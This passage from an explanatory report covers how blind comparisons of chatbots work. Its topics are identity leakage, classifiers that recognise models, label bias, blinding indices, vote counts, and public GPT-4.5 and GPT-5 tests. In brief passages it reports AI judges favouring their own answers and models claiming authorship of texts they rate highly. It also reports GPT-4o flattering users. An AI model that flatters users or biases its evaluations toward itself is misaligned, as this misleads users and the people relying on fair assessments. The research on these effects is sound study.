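Access to the source helps too, but its form matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people different tools for checking an AI's answers. People worked faster with either relevant passages or AI-written explanations than with the full document, with no overall loss of accuracy. But they missed more of the AI's errors when they had the explanations. Unlike a passage, which leaves readers to decide whether the answer is right, an explanation that recommends a verdict gives them another plausible text to accept.

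Specialists may recognise some false claims without looking them up. Domain experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) spotted wrong mathematical symbols in otherwise accurate text. They also complained that long answers made the information they needed hard to find.

Expertise can also change judgments of style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had graduate training in creative writing with 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI had only been prompted to imitate an author, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for its quality, while the others preferred the AI's. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more (0.41 against 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Low agreement among the general readers may just reflect varied tastes,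 and the experiment didn't test whether anyone noticed factual errors.

Extra time alone may not help much. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found almost no correlation (0.099) between how long people spent judging a claim and whether they judged it correctly. People probably spend longer on harder claims, though, which could hide a real benefit. Testing this would require assigning the time at random. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and said that checking was overwhelming. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts to think harder, given to people reviewing AI-written drafts. Most made no significant difference to how many errors people missed.

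People respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and set it to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less when they saw more errors. A mistake in a diagram is probably easier to spot than a wrong date in a fluent paragraph, so people may notice an improvement in a model's diagrams sooner than an equally large improvement in its factual accuracy.

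## When blinding fails and how to design a better test

Even when a model's name is hidden, judges may recognise its writing style and vote based on which model they think wrote the answer. This identity leakage distorts a result only if judges guess the model correctly and the guess changes their votes. Researchers have studied recognition far more than its effect on votes, and have mostly tested whether software, rather than people, can recognise a model.

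### How recognisable models are

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) gave the same prompts to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, then trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each to identify which model wrote an answer. It was correct for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Plain formatting doesn't stop a classifier from telling models apart. Among four smaller open models, the classifier was 96.3% accurate on ordinary answers, 91.4% when the researchers told the models to avoid formatting, and 93.0% when they asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words. Shuffling the words of an answer barely lowered accuracy, so word choice carries much of the signal.

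In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) took answers by eight models and removed more and more of the visible clues to which model wrote them. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 81.4% |
| Openings and endings cut | 76.1% |
| Formatting removed as well | 71.9% |
| Capitals, punctuation and emoji removed as well | 67.0% |
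| An AI paraphrase of the whole answer, with all the same clues removed | 55.9% |

These classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, but the best current chatbots don't need any. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed them a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least 97% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Their explanations associated GPT models with hedged claims, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with piled-up adjectives and clichés.

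However, they could rarely name the version. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. When a new Claude model is compared with its predecessor, a judge who recognises both answers as Claude's still doesn't know which came from the newer model. Versions do differ somewhat. After training on examples, Modarres and colleagues' classifier could tell Llama 3.1 70B from the later Llama 3.3 70B 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leakage is therefore probably a larger problem when comparing different companies' models than when comparing versions of one model.

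### Whether people recognise them too

No published test appears to have measured whether ordinary people can tell one chatbot's writing from another's. The closest evidence comes from images. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed 69 people nine sample images from each of two image generators, then asked them to sort ten new images by source. They were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a classifier. A one-sentence hint about what to look for raised their accuracy to 71.6%.

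Experiments suggest that practice helps people tell AI writing from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably tell AI news articles from human ones. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025) reports that such users also reliably spotted articles by Claude, which several of them had never used. One of them, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, did worse with Claude, catching only 80% of its articles. Arena visitors who compare chatbots as a hobby may likewise recognise models more often than the general public.

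Even when an answer reveals its source, judges may not use that information. *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied human choices between AI descriptions of the emotions in video clips. Software could identify which of seven systems had written a description with 99.5% accuracy. Picking the system with the better overall record predicted 66% of people's choices. That could be because people recognised the systems or because they liked some systems' descriptions better. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants could tell therapists' answers from AI answers well above chance, but this ability did not significantly predict their ratings.

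A rough calculation shows how much partial recognition could matter. Suppose seeing a famous name raises a model's share of the vote by 8 percentage points, and judges act on a guess as strongly as on a printed name. Correct guesses then add 8 points and wrong ones subtract 8. If people recognised text as well as Peng and colleagues' participants recognised images, the average gain would be 0.626 × 8 − 0.374 × 8, or about 2 points. The true figure would probably be lower, since people should trust a guess less than a printed name. Leakage also makes vote manipulation easier, because anyone who can recognise a model can vote for it every time.

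### AI judges with names hidden and shown

Researchers have tested AI judges both with and without showing them which model wrote each answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, including its own, without seeing which model wrote them.

A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each answer got from its own model with the average rank it got from the other seven:

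self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's self-preference is +2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest self-preference, at 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rival answers, but its self-preference was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked those answers highly.

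On 200 of the questions, the team repeated the ranking with the true names shown. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so most of it doesn't depend on seeing a name. The models may prefer their own style, or they may prefer answers that match their own views of good medical advice. The researchers had not finished checking the rankings against physicians' judgments, so they couldn't yet tell how often a model was right to favour its own answer.

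False names had much larger effects in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote short blog posts on ten titles, then picked the best post for each title when the posts were labeled with no names, true names or false names. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without names, 11% with its own name on them and 51% with Claude's name on them. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without names, 60% with its own name and 18% with Gemini's. Ratings of specific qualities, such as coherence, changed much less, by up to 12 percentage points. The exact percentages are unreliable because the experiment used only ten titles and the paper gives no margins of error, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

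The two results measure different things. In the blog experiment, all three judges tended to favour Claude's name and penalise Gemini's. Ansari and colleagues' self-preference measure can't detect a bias that all judges share. If showing the name "Claude Opus 5" made all eight judges move its answer up one place, the two ranks in the formula would change equally and self-preference would stay the same. Their result shows that names did not make models favour themselves more, but names could still have changed the overall ranking. The blog experiment also used older models and a task with no correct answer, which may have made names more influential.

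A third experiment supports the idea that models don't automatically favour their own names. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, and varied what they told the models about the author. Three of the four agreed slightly less when told they had written the statement themselves.

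None of these experiments tested human judges. An AI judge's response to the name "Gemini" comes from its training, whereas a person's may come from advertising, news or months of use. But the experiments show that hiding names leaves some biases in place, and that a test can miss a label effect if every judge shares it.

### Checking whether a test was blind

The simplest check is to ask judges which model they think wrote each answer. Medical researchers do the same in drug trials, where they ask patients whether they think they got the drug or a placebo. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare ways to score the guesses. One is the Bang index, which researchers calculate separately for each group:

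index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know"

It runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. Zero means that correct and wrong guesses balance out. Here is an invented example with 100 responses about each of two models:

| True source | Guessed "new" | Guessed "old" | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 50 | 30 | 20 | (50 − 30)/100 = 0.20 |
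| Old model | 35 | 45 | 20 | (45 − 35)/100 = 0.10 |

As a rule of thumb, researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, although some allow up to 0.3 in either direction. With 100 responses, the 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about 0.03 to 0.37, so the new model's result could mean almost perfect blinding or a serious failure. For the soloists who tried violins near Paris, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated −0.09 for the new violins and 0.14 for the old ones, which fits the earlier finding that the soloists couldn't tell new violins from old.

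Either index can mislead on its own. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that they had, for a perfect score of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had a sham treatment also guessed that they had real acupuncture, for a score of −0.81. Patients mostly believed they had the real treatment whichever they got, and the average of the two scores, about 0.10, correctly reflects that they could barely tell the difference. The same could happen if judges assumed that every impressive answer came from the newest model. In the invented example, the average is 0.15, so by the same reasoning as in the 8-point calculation, up to about 15% of the label effect could remain in the blind result.

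"Don't know" answers are also hard to interpret. In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) report that 29% of patients at one hospital in a heart trial answered "don't know", compared with 72% at another. They suspect the difference came from how staff talked to patients, and they recommend making everyone guess.

Judges can guess the source of an answer correctly without recognising the writing. A judge who likes an answer may conclude that it came from the better model, just as a patient who gets better may conclude that she had the real drug. AI models seem to reason this way about their own work. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that they often claim to have written texts they consider better. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients to guess their treatment before it has had time to work, but a reader sees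 an answer's quality and style at the same time. One solution is to have a separate group, who don't vote, guess the source and explain their reasons. This also avoids drawing the voters' attention to the models' identities.

### A test that separates model, label and style

Good blinding still leaves style in the answers, and a blind test can't show how much a name would have mattered. A better test varies the name and the style separately. Morabito and colleagues crossed models with descriptions, but a fuller design would also cover style and correctness:

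1. Give an old and a new model the same questions and save their answers, so that every judge sees the same text.
2. Make a second copy of each answer in a common style, with similar length, tone and formatting but the same content.
3. Show each judge an old answer beside a new one, choosing at random between the original and common-style pairs.
4. Also choose at random whether the pair has no names, the true names or swapped names.
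5. Include questions with known correct answers.

Each judge should see a question only once, with the answers in random positions. The organisers should tell the judges afterwards that some names were false. They should also check whether judges recognised a model's writing under a swapped name, because those judges may ignore the name, which would make the label effect look too small.

The numbers below are invented. They show how often judges prefer the new model's answer, followed by the equivalent lead on the 400-point rating scale.

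| Answers shown | No names | True names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original style | 60% (70 points) | 66% (115 points) | 54% (28 points) |
| Common style | 55% (35 points) | 61% (78 points) | 49% (−7 points) |

True names help the new model about as much as swapped names hurt it, so the gap between the two conditions is twice the label effect. In the original style, the label effect is (115 − 28)/2, or about 44 points.

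Averaging the same two conditions cancels out the effect of the names and leaves the model's lead, which is (115 + 28)/2, or about 72 points. This is close to the 70-point lead without names, as it should be if the names simply add to or subtract from the lead.

When the model names are hidden, rewriting both answers in the same style cuts the lead from 70 points to 35. Style therefore accounts for 35 points, and the other 35 come from substance and any style the rewriting missed.

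A sighted test of the original answers would have shown only the 66%. Less than a third of that 115-point lead comes from the content of the new model's answers.

The no-name condition also shows whether names make judges less sensitive to real differences, as seeing the loudspeakers did in Toole and Olive's experiment. Suppose the new model won 64% of votes with true names and 44% with swapped names, which are leads of 100 and −42 Elo points, and led by 70 points without names. The two leads with names average 29 points, so judges who saw names would be paying less attention to the answers themselves.

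### Questions with known answers

Neither the names nor the rewriting can show whether judges prefer correct answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the test includes 100 questions with known answers, and that the new model gets 80 right and the old one 70. The new model is then more capable on these questions, whatever the judges think.

The useful pairs for testing the judges are those in which only one model is right. Suppose the new model alone is right on 18 questions and the old model alone on 8. Judges who always chose the correct answer would prefer the new model in 18 of these 26 pairs, or 69%. If they chose the correct answer only 70% of the time, the new model would win 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 8 = 15 pairs, or 58%. The votes would understate the improvement because the judges miss errors.

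Comparing judges' choices in the two styles shows whether the original presentation helps wrong answers win. For example, judges might choose the correct answer 70% of the time in the common style but only 60% in the original style. Estimating these percentages reliably would require many more than 26 such pairs.

### How many votes the test needs

A model that wins 55% of decisive votes is 35 rating points ahead, but a small test could easily miss a lead of that size. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference four times out of five. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of votes needed to tell 55% from 50% is then:

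n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much single votes vary, and the 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because that difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

| True win rate | Rating lead | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
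| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 |
| 60% | 70 points | 190 |

These figures count only decisive votes, so if a fifth of all votes are ties, the 55% case needs about 975 votes in total. The formula also assumes that votes are independent. If each judge votes ten times and votes by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 1,130 decisive votes. Huang and colleagues compared 11 chatbots with 795 first-round votes, which would have been just enough for one pair if all the votes were decisive and independent.

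Measuring the style effect takes more votes because both win rates are uncertain. Distinguishing a 60% win rate in the original style from 55% in the common style requires about 1,530 votes for each style. The label effect is easier to detect because swapping the names doubles the gap. Distinguishing 66% from 54% requires about 260 votes per condition.

With 780 votes in each of the six conditions, the test needs 4,680 votes in total. Each vote counts towards several comparisons, so each style gets 2,340 votes, more than the 1,530 it needs. This works only if style has about the same effect whichever names the judges see.

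### What a common style costs

Testers can match the models' styles by asking both for short, plain answers, as a public blind test of GPT-5 did by limiting formatting. But a model told to be brief may leave out useful content. Rewriting the finished answers avoids this, but the rewriter may drop a caveat or correct a mistake, so someone has to check each rewrite against the original.

The same rewriter should handle both answers, because rewriters leave recognisable patterns in the text. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that classifiers could identify which of two models had polished an academic abstract about 80% to 90% of the time. Even a shared rewriter won't remove every trace of the original author, since Modarres and colleagues' classifier still did much better than chance after a full paraphrase.

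The larger problem is that giving answers a common style also removes formatting that helps readers, and shortening them may cut useful content. In the invented example, the 35 points for style could therefore reflect a better explanation, a more attractive page, or both.

A practical task could help show whether formatting makes an answer more useful or only more pleasant to read. The organisers could ask people to use an answer, for example to find the cheapest loan and its total cost, and record their speed and accuracy. If people do better with the original formatting than with the common style, at least part of the style effect is a gain in usefulness. If they prefer the original but do no better with it, the formatting may only be more pleasant to read, or the task may be too easy to show a benefit.

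## What blind comparisons of new and old models show

Two OpenAI launches in 2025 led to public blind tests of a new model against an old one. In almost every test, the older model was GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The tests were much simpler than the six-condition design, but each launch also drew a strong reaction from people who knew which model they were using, so blind judgments can be compared with informed ones.

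### GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's testers

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest chat model yet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first AI that "felt like talking to a thoughtful person" (Fortune, 2025). But the AI critic Gary Marcus called it a "nothingburger", and an anonymous expert called it a "lemon" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI May Have Really Screwed Up With GPT-4.5*).

OpenAI's own testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o. The win rates below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), and DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* shows which kind of request each rate applies to.

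| Kind of request | Testers preferred GPT-4.5 | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 56.8% | 48 points |
| Professional | 63.2% | 94 points |
| Everyday | 57.0% | 49 points |

These leads are moderate. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz quotes the podcaster Nathan Labenz, who recalled that the original GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 only 70% of the time, a lead of about 147 points. Many people remember GPT-4 as a huge improvement, and the lead in the professional result is nearly two thirds as large.

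OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of testers or say whether they knew which model wrote which answer. If they did, knowing that GPT-4.5 was newer may have swayed them in its favor. It also doesn't mention ties, and any ties would make the true lead larger than the table suggests. If a tenth of the everyday comparisons were ties, GPT-4.5 won 57% and lost 33%, a lead of about 95 points instead of 49.

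GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o is clearer on benchmarks. GPT-4.5 answered 71.4% of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 53.6% for GPT-4o. It solved 36.7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, against 9.3%, and answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2%.

OpenAI also wanted to show an improvement that such benchmarks can't measure. In one of its examples, a user says they are having a hard time after failing a test. GPT-4o replies with six numbered suggestions, while GPT-4.5 offers a few sympathetic sentences and asks whether the user wants to talk or be distracted. Both replies are reasonable, so a preference for either depends mostly on what the user wanted at that moment.

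### One win in five prompts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted answers from GPT-4.5 and an older model to five prompts and asked people on X to vote without knowing which model wrote which answer. The older model won four of the five rounds. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) identifies the older model as GPT-4o, though other accounts call it GPT-4. *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (Blockchain News, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 received 56%, 43% and 35% of the votes on the first three prompts.

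Everyone in this poll voted on the same five pairs of answers. Adding voters would show more precisely which of two jokes people prefer, but it wouldn't show which model usually writes better jokes. A comparison of the models has to use the prompt as the unit of analysis.

If the models were equally good, each of the five prompts would be like a coin toss, giving 32 equally likely outcomes. GPT-4.5 wins no prompts in one of these outcomes and exactly one prompt in five of them, so the chance that it wins at most one is 6/32. It is equally likely to win at least four, so the chance of a result at least as lopsided as Karpathy's is 12/32, or about 0.38.

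If each model were equally likely to win each prompt, a 5–0 result in either direction would have a probability of 2/32, or about 0.06, so no outcome of a five-prompt poll could meet the usual 5% standard. The poll also doesn't rule out that GPT-4.5 is better. If most voters preferred its answers on 57% of all such prompts, it would still win at most one of five about 11% of the time. The 780 votes calculated earlier for detecting a 55% win rate would have the same weakness if they all came from only a few prompts.

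### The argument about taste

Karpathy himself preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time. He suggested that "high taste" testers had noticed qualities that most voters missed, according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025). Some people who replied to him agreed that the voters had poor taste.

This is possible, since readers with training in creative writing also disagreed with other readers in the experiment on AI trained on copyrighted books. However, Karpathy knew which answers came from GPT-4.5, so his own judgment wasn't blind. Mowshowitz, who thinks GPT-4.5 does have excellent taste, voted without trying to work out which answers came from it, and he agreed with the public on four of the five prompts. He also warns that the idea of taste can become circular if good taste just means preferring what people with good taste prefer.

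A fair test would choose the judges by an independent standard, such as experience as a fiction editor, before they saw any answers. It would also hide the models' names and use many more prompts. If the editors agreed with one another and preferred GPT-4.5 while the public didn't, that would be good evidence that the public was missing something. Karpathy himself feared that informal checks "are misleading and there is too much opportunity for confirmation bias".

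Chatbot Arena's voters, who supply their own prompts, rated GPT-4.5 more favorably. It led many of the site's categories, including creative writing, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. This weakens the argument that ordinary voters can't appreciate the model. But by April, an updated GPT-4o had caught up with it or passed it in most categories, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Can the Updated GPT-4o Really Beat GPT-4.5?*. Since OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o under the same name, tests from different months may have used different versions of the "old" model.

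### The reaction to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it also removed the older models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users had lost a model their work depended on. Others suspected ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. Many missed GPT-4o's personality, and one user's post saying the model had helped them through anxiety and depression received 10,000 upvotes. Within days, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back.

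The complaints varied. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) looked at posts in Japanese and English. One Japanese user had "cried all morning" over the loss of a friend, while an English-speaking user complained that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself. A blind test can show whether people still prefer GPT-4o's answers when they don't know which model wrote them, but it can't measure the loss of a companion or the annoyance of a forced switch.

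An anonymous developer soon built a website to test this. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two unlabelled answers in each, and then learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. The developer doesn't appear to have published the votes, and people who post their results may differ from those who don't.

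A single person's score is also weak evidence. Someone who picked at random for ten rounds would favour one model by at least 7 to 3 about a third of the time. In a five-round test, random picks would give a 4–1 or 5–0 result with probability 0.38, the same as for Karpathy's poll.

The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise they would be too easy to tell apart. This made the test less like ordinary use. GPT-4o's fans said they missed its warm, expansive replies, and the instruction to be brief removed much of that. The site also used a version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first, so it didn't test the model at its most capable.

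### Surge AI's paid evaluators

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran a larger test that kept the models' usual style. It paid 490 people to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on personal subjects, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat, but not science or difficult reasoning. They saw the answers as "Model A" and "Model B" in random order, rated each on qualities such as tone and emotional intelligence, and explained their ratings. The work took 750 hours, or about 53 minutes per conversation.

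GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons and GPT-5 won 43%, with 9% ties. Surge calls this a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, but the result doesn't support that. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 408 of 774 comparisons (52.7%), a lead of 19 Elo points with a 95% interval from 5 points behind to 44 ahead. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

The models had different strengths in the detailed ratings. Evaluators thought GPT-5 was better at inviting further conversation, but that GPT-4o sounded less robotic. They saw some flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update to GPT-4o that April.

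When one evaluator described a lack of success in dating, GPT-4o mostly offered reassurance, while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator preferred GPT-5 for its practical advice. Another evaluator found GPT-5's advice useful and logical but preferred GPT-4o, which felt more like talking to a friend. The two evaluators wanted different things, so they could both have judged the answers correctly.

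Surge says it funded the study on its own and didn't work with any AI developer. It has a commercial reason to show that human evaluation reveals what benchmarks miss, but no obvious reason to favour either model.

### Seven readers and twenty stories

A later paper, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), tested whether GPT-5's reputation for coldness holds for its fiction. GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote short stories from the same 20 premises, with GPT-5 writing at two levels of reasoning effort. Seven students of English or psychology then read the stories in pairs without knowing which model wrote them.

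The readers preferred GPT-5's stories 60.0% of the time at the lower level and 62.9% at the higher one. The 140 votes at each level came from only seven people and 20 pairs of stories. The researchers allowed for this and, for the 60.0% result, got an interval from 43% to 78%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference. A simpler calculation that treats the votes as independent would give a 95% interval from about 52% to 68%, which would suggest a real preference.

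In the more specific ratings, readers found GPT-5's stories more empathetic than GPT-4o's 69% of the time at both levels, with both intervals entirely above 50%. This is surprising given the complaints about GPT-5. The result may partly be luck, because the study tested many qualities without adjusting for the number of tests. Writing a moving story is also different from comforting a user. Still, the result does not support the idea that readers find everything GPT-5 writes cold.

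The readers rarely agreed. Across all the comparisons, which also included two DeepSeek models, one reader chose the model trained to reason 80% of the time and another chose it 37% of the time. An AI judge chose it in 98% of pairs. The researchers had tuned that judge to match people's ratings of earlier stories, so this result suggests that an AI judge can match human taste when stories differ a lot in quality but not when they are close in quality.

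### Why the tests gave different answers

None of the GPT-5 tests found a clear winner, so chance alone could explain why their results favored different models. They also measured different things.

| | Blind-voting site | Surge AI | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Anyone who visited | 490 paid evaluators | 7 students |
| Prompts | Preset, from creative to technical | Evaluators' own, on personal subjects | 20 story premises |
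| Style | Short and unformatted | The models' own | Prose fiction |
| Preferred model | GPT-5, slightly, in posted results | GPT-4o, slightly | GPT-5, slightly |

Visitors to the site had probably followed the argument about GPT-5, and some may have wanted to prove a point. Surge recruited its evaluators and paid them to think about each answer. Their task was also closer to how fans used GPT-4o, since they could bring up something that mattered to them and judge the model's response.

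Longer conversations might have produced a different result. A warm tone that appeals at first may become tiresome by the tenth message, and a model that asks good follow-up questions can use the answers in later replies. Surge calls its comparisons conversations, but it describes one prompt followed by a reply from each model, so it is unclear how many continued past the first reply.

The result can also depend on what the organisers tell judges to look for. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had models write the next line of dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Raters compared each line with the writer's own, without knowing the source of either, and said whether the model's line was a reasonable way to continue the conversation. In one dialogue about choosing a car, a model replied with a list of six questions,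 which a rater judged unreasonable. A judge looking for thorough help might have liked the list.

Which model seems warmer also depends on how people define warmth. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) scored AI models on simulated conversations with people who needed support. GPT-4o, which has a reputation for warmth, scored lower than GPT-5.1 and two Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.8. It gave more advice and did less to encourage people to keep talking. Users who called GPT-4o warm may have meant something else, such as enthusiasm, praise or a familiar voice.

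### Updates that nobody announced

In all these tests, people compared two answers side by side. In ordinary use, they see one model at a time and may not know when a developer has replaced it. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people notice such a change in face recognition rather than in chatbots.

Researchers gave 252 people eight searches each. In each search, participants looked for other pictures of a person in an American Civil War photograph, using results from either a 2017 Microsoft model or its 2021 successor. The new model was much better. On these photographs, it found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one, and returned an average of 20 results instead of 378. The researchers chose the model at random for each search and didn't reveal which it was. After every search except the first, participants said whether they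 thought the model had changed.

| What had happened | Said it had changed | Said it was the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model had changed | 56.98% | 43.02% |
| The model was the same | 61.62% | 38.38% |

People reported a change 56.98% of the time when the model had changed, and slightly more often when it hadn't. Overall they were right 48.87% of the time, which is close to chance. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at noticing a change than at recognising that nothing had changed. A simpler explanation is that people said "changed" about 59% of the time whether or not the model had changed. Most searches used a different photograph, so a hard photograph after an easy one could easily have made it seem that the model was different.

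Yet the same people rated the new model as more accurate. On a scale from −100 to 100, it averaged 33.62 and the old model 18.32, a difference far too large to be chance. These results are compatible because ratings of the same model varied enormously from one search to the next. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 56 points, while the models' averages were only 15 points apart. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a search with the new model would get a higher rating than one with the old model only about 58% of the time. That difference is too small for one person to notice after a few searches, but it becomes clear when averaged over 2,000 searches.

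Participants' performance also improved less than the model's own scores. With the new model, they identified 62.64% of the correct matches in their results, up from 56.05%, and made wrong identifications about as often as before.

In a second study, ten regular users of a Civil War photo site could switch between the models, this time labeled "old" and "new". They chose the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Their explanations were less reliable than their choices. Some thought the old model was slower, although both returned results equally fast.

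Chatbot users might be better or worse at noticing a change. A new chatbot can have an obviously different tone, but its mistakes are often harder to see than a photograph of the wrong man.

### What a win rate says about capability

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in OpenAI's announcement but won only 57% of comparisons on everyday requests. One would expect this if both models handle most everyday requests well. Suppose a new model gives much better answers to 20% of requests and wins 80% of the votes on those, while the two models are equally good on the rest and split the votes evenly. The new model then wins 56% of the votes overall (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5), a lead of about 42 Elo points.

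If voters prefer the old model's style, so that the new one wins only 40% of the votes when the answers are equally good, the new model's overall share falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 48%. It then trails by 14 Elo points, even though it is just as capable as before. A model with no new abilities but a slightly more pleasant style could also win 56% of the votes on every kind of request, the same total that the improved model gets when voters have no style preference.

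Breaking the votes down by request can help distinguish these cases, since capability gains should be concentrated in requests the old model handles badly. GPT-4.5's higher win rate on professional requests fits that pattern, although its style may also have suited those requests better.

The choice of prompts also affects which model wins. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o from the point of view of several imaginary users, mainly using AI judges. With standard benchmark prompts, the judges favoured GPT-4o for beginners and intermediate users. When the researchers tailored the prompts to each user, GPT-5.1's win rate rose sharply. Ordinary paraphrases mostly didn't change which model won, so the tailoring probably caused the reversal.

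A blind vote is most informative about requests like the ones people voted on. In Surge's study, evaluators were almost evenly divided between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which is useful to know for someone who wants a chatbot for late-night conversation. Surge left out questions like physics problems, so the study is almost no help in choosing a model for those.

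## Why an unchanged model can seem to get worse

Users have complained that almost every popular chatbot "got dumber". VentureBeat reported that one paying subscriber wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone "from being a great assistant sous-chef to dishwasher". Fortune (2026) described similar anger about Claude. In October, Walker (2026) asked readers about Gemini in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?*

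When users complain that a model has become worse, the product may have changed, or their judgment of it, or both. Either change would lead to the same complaints. In 2023, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber and suggested that people noticed more problems because they were using it more, The Hindu reported.

### Products that did change

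Days after Welinder's denial, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) showed that GPT-4 had changed a great deal. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions on the same tests.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Told prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Medical exam questions correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
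| Code that passed after removing extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions requiring several facts from Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The prompt in the prime number test included an instruction to reason step by step. The June version did not follow it. Its answers averaged about four characters, down from 638, and it called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so it scored about 50%. Without the instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage over the June version came from writing out the steps.

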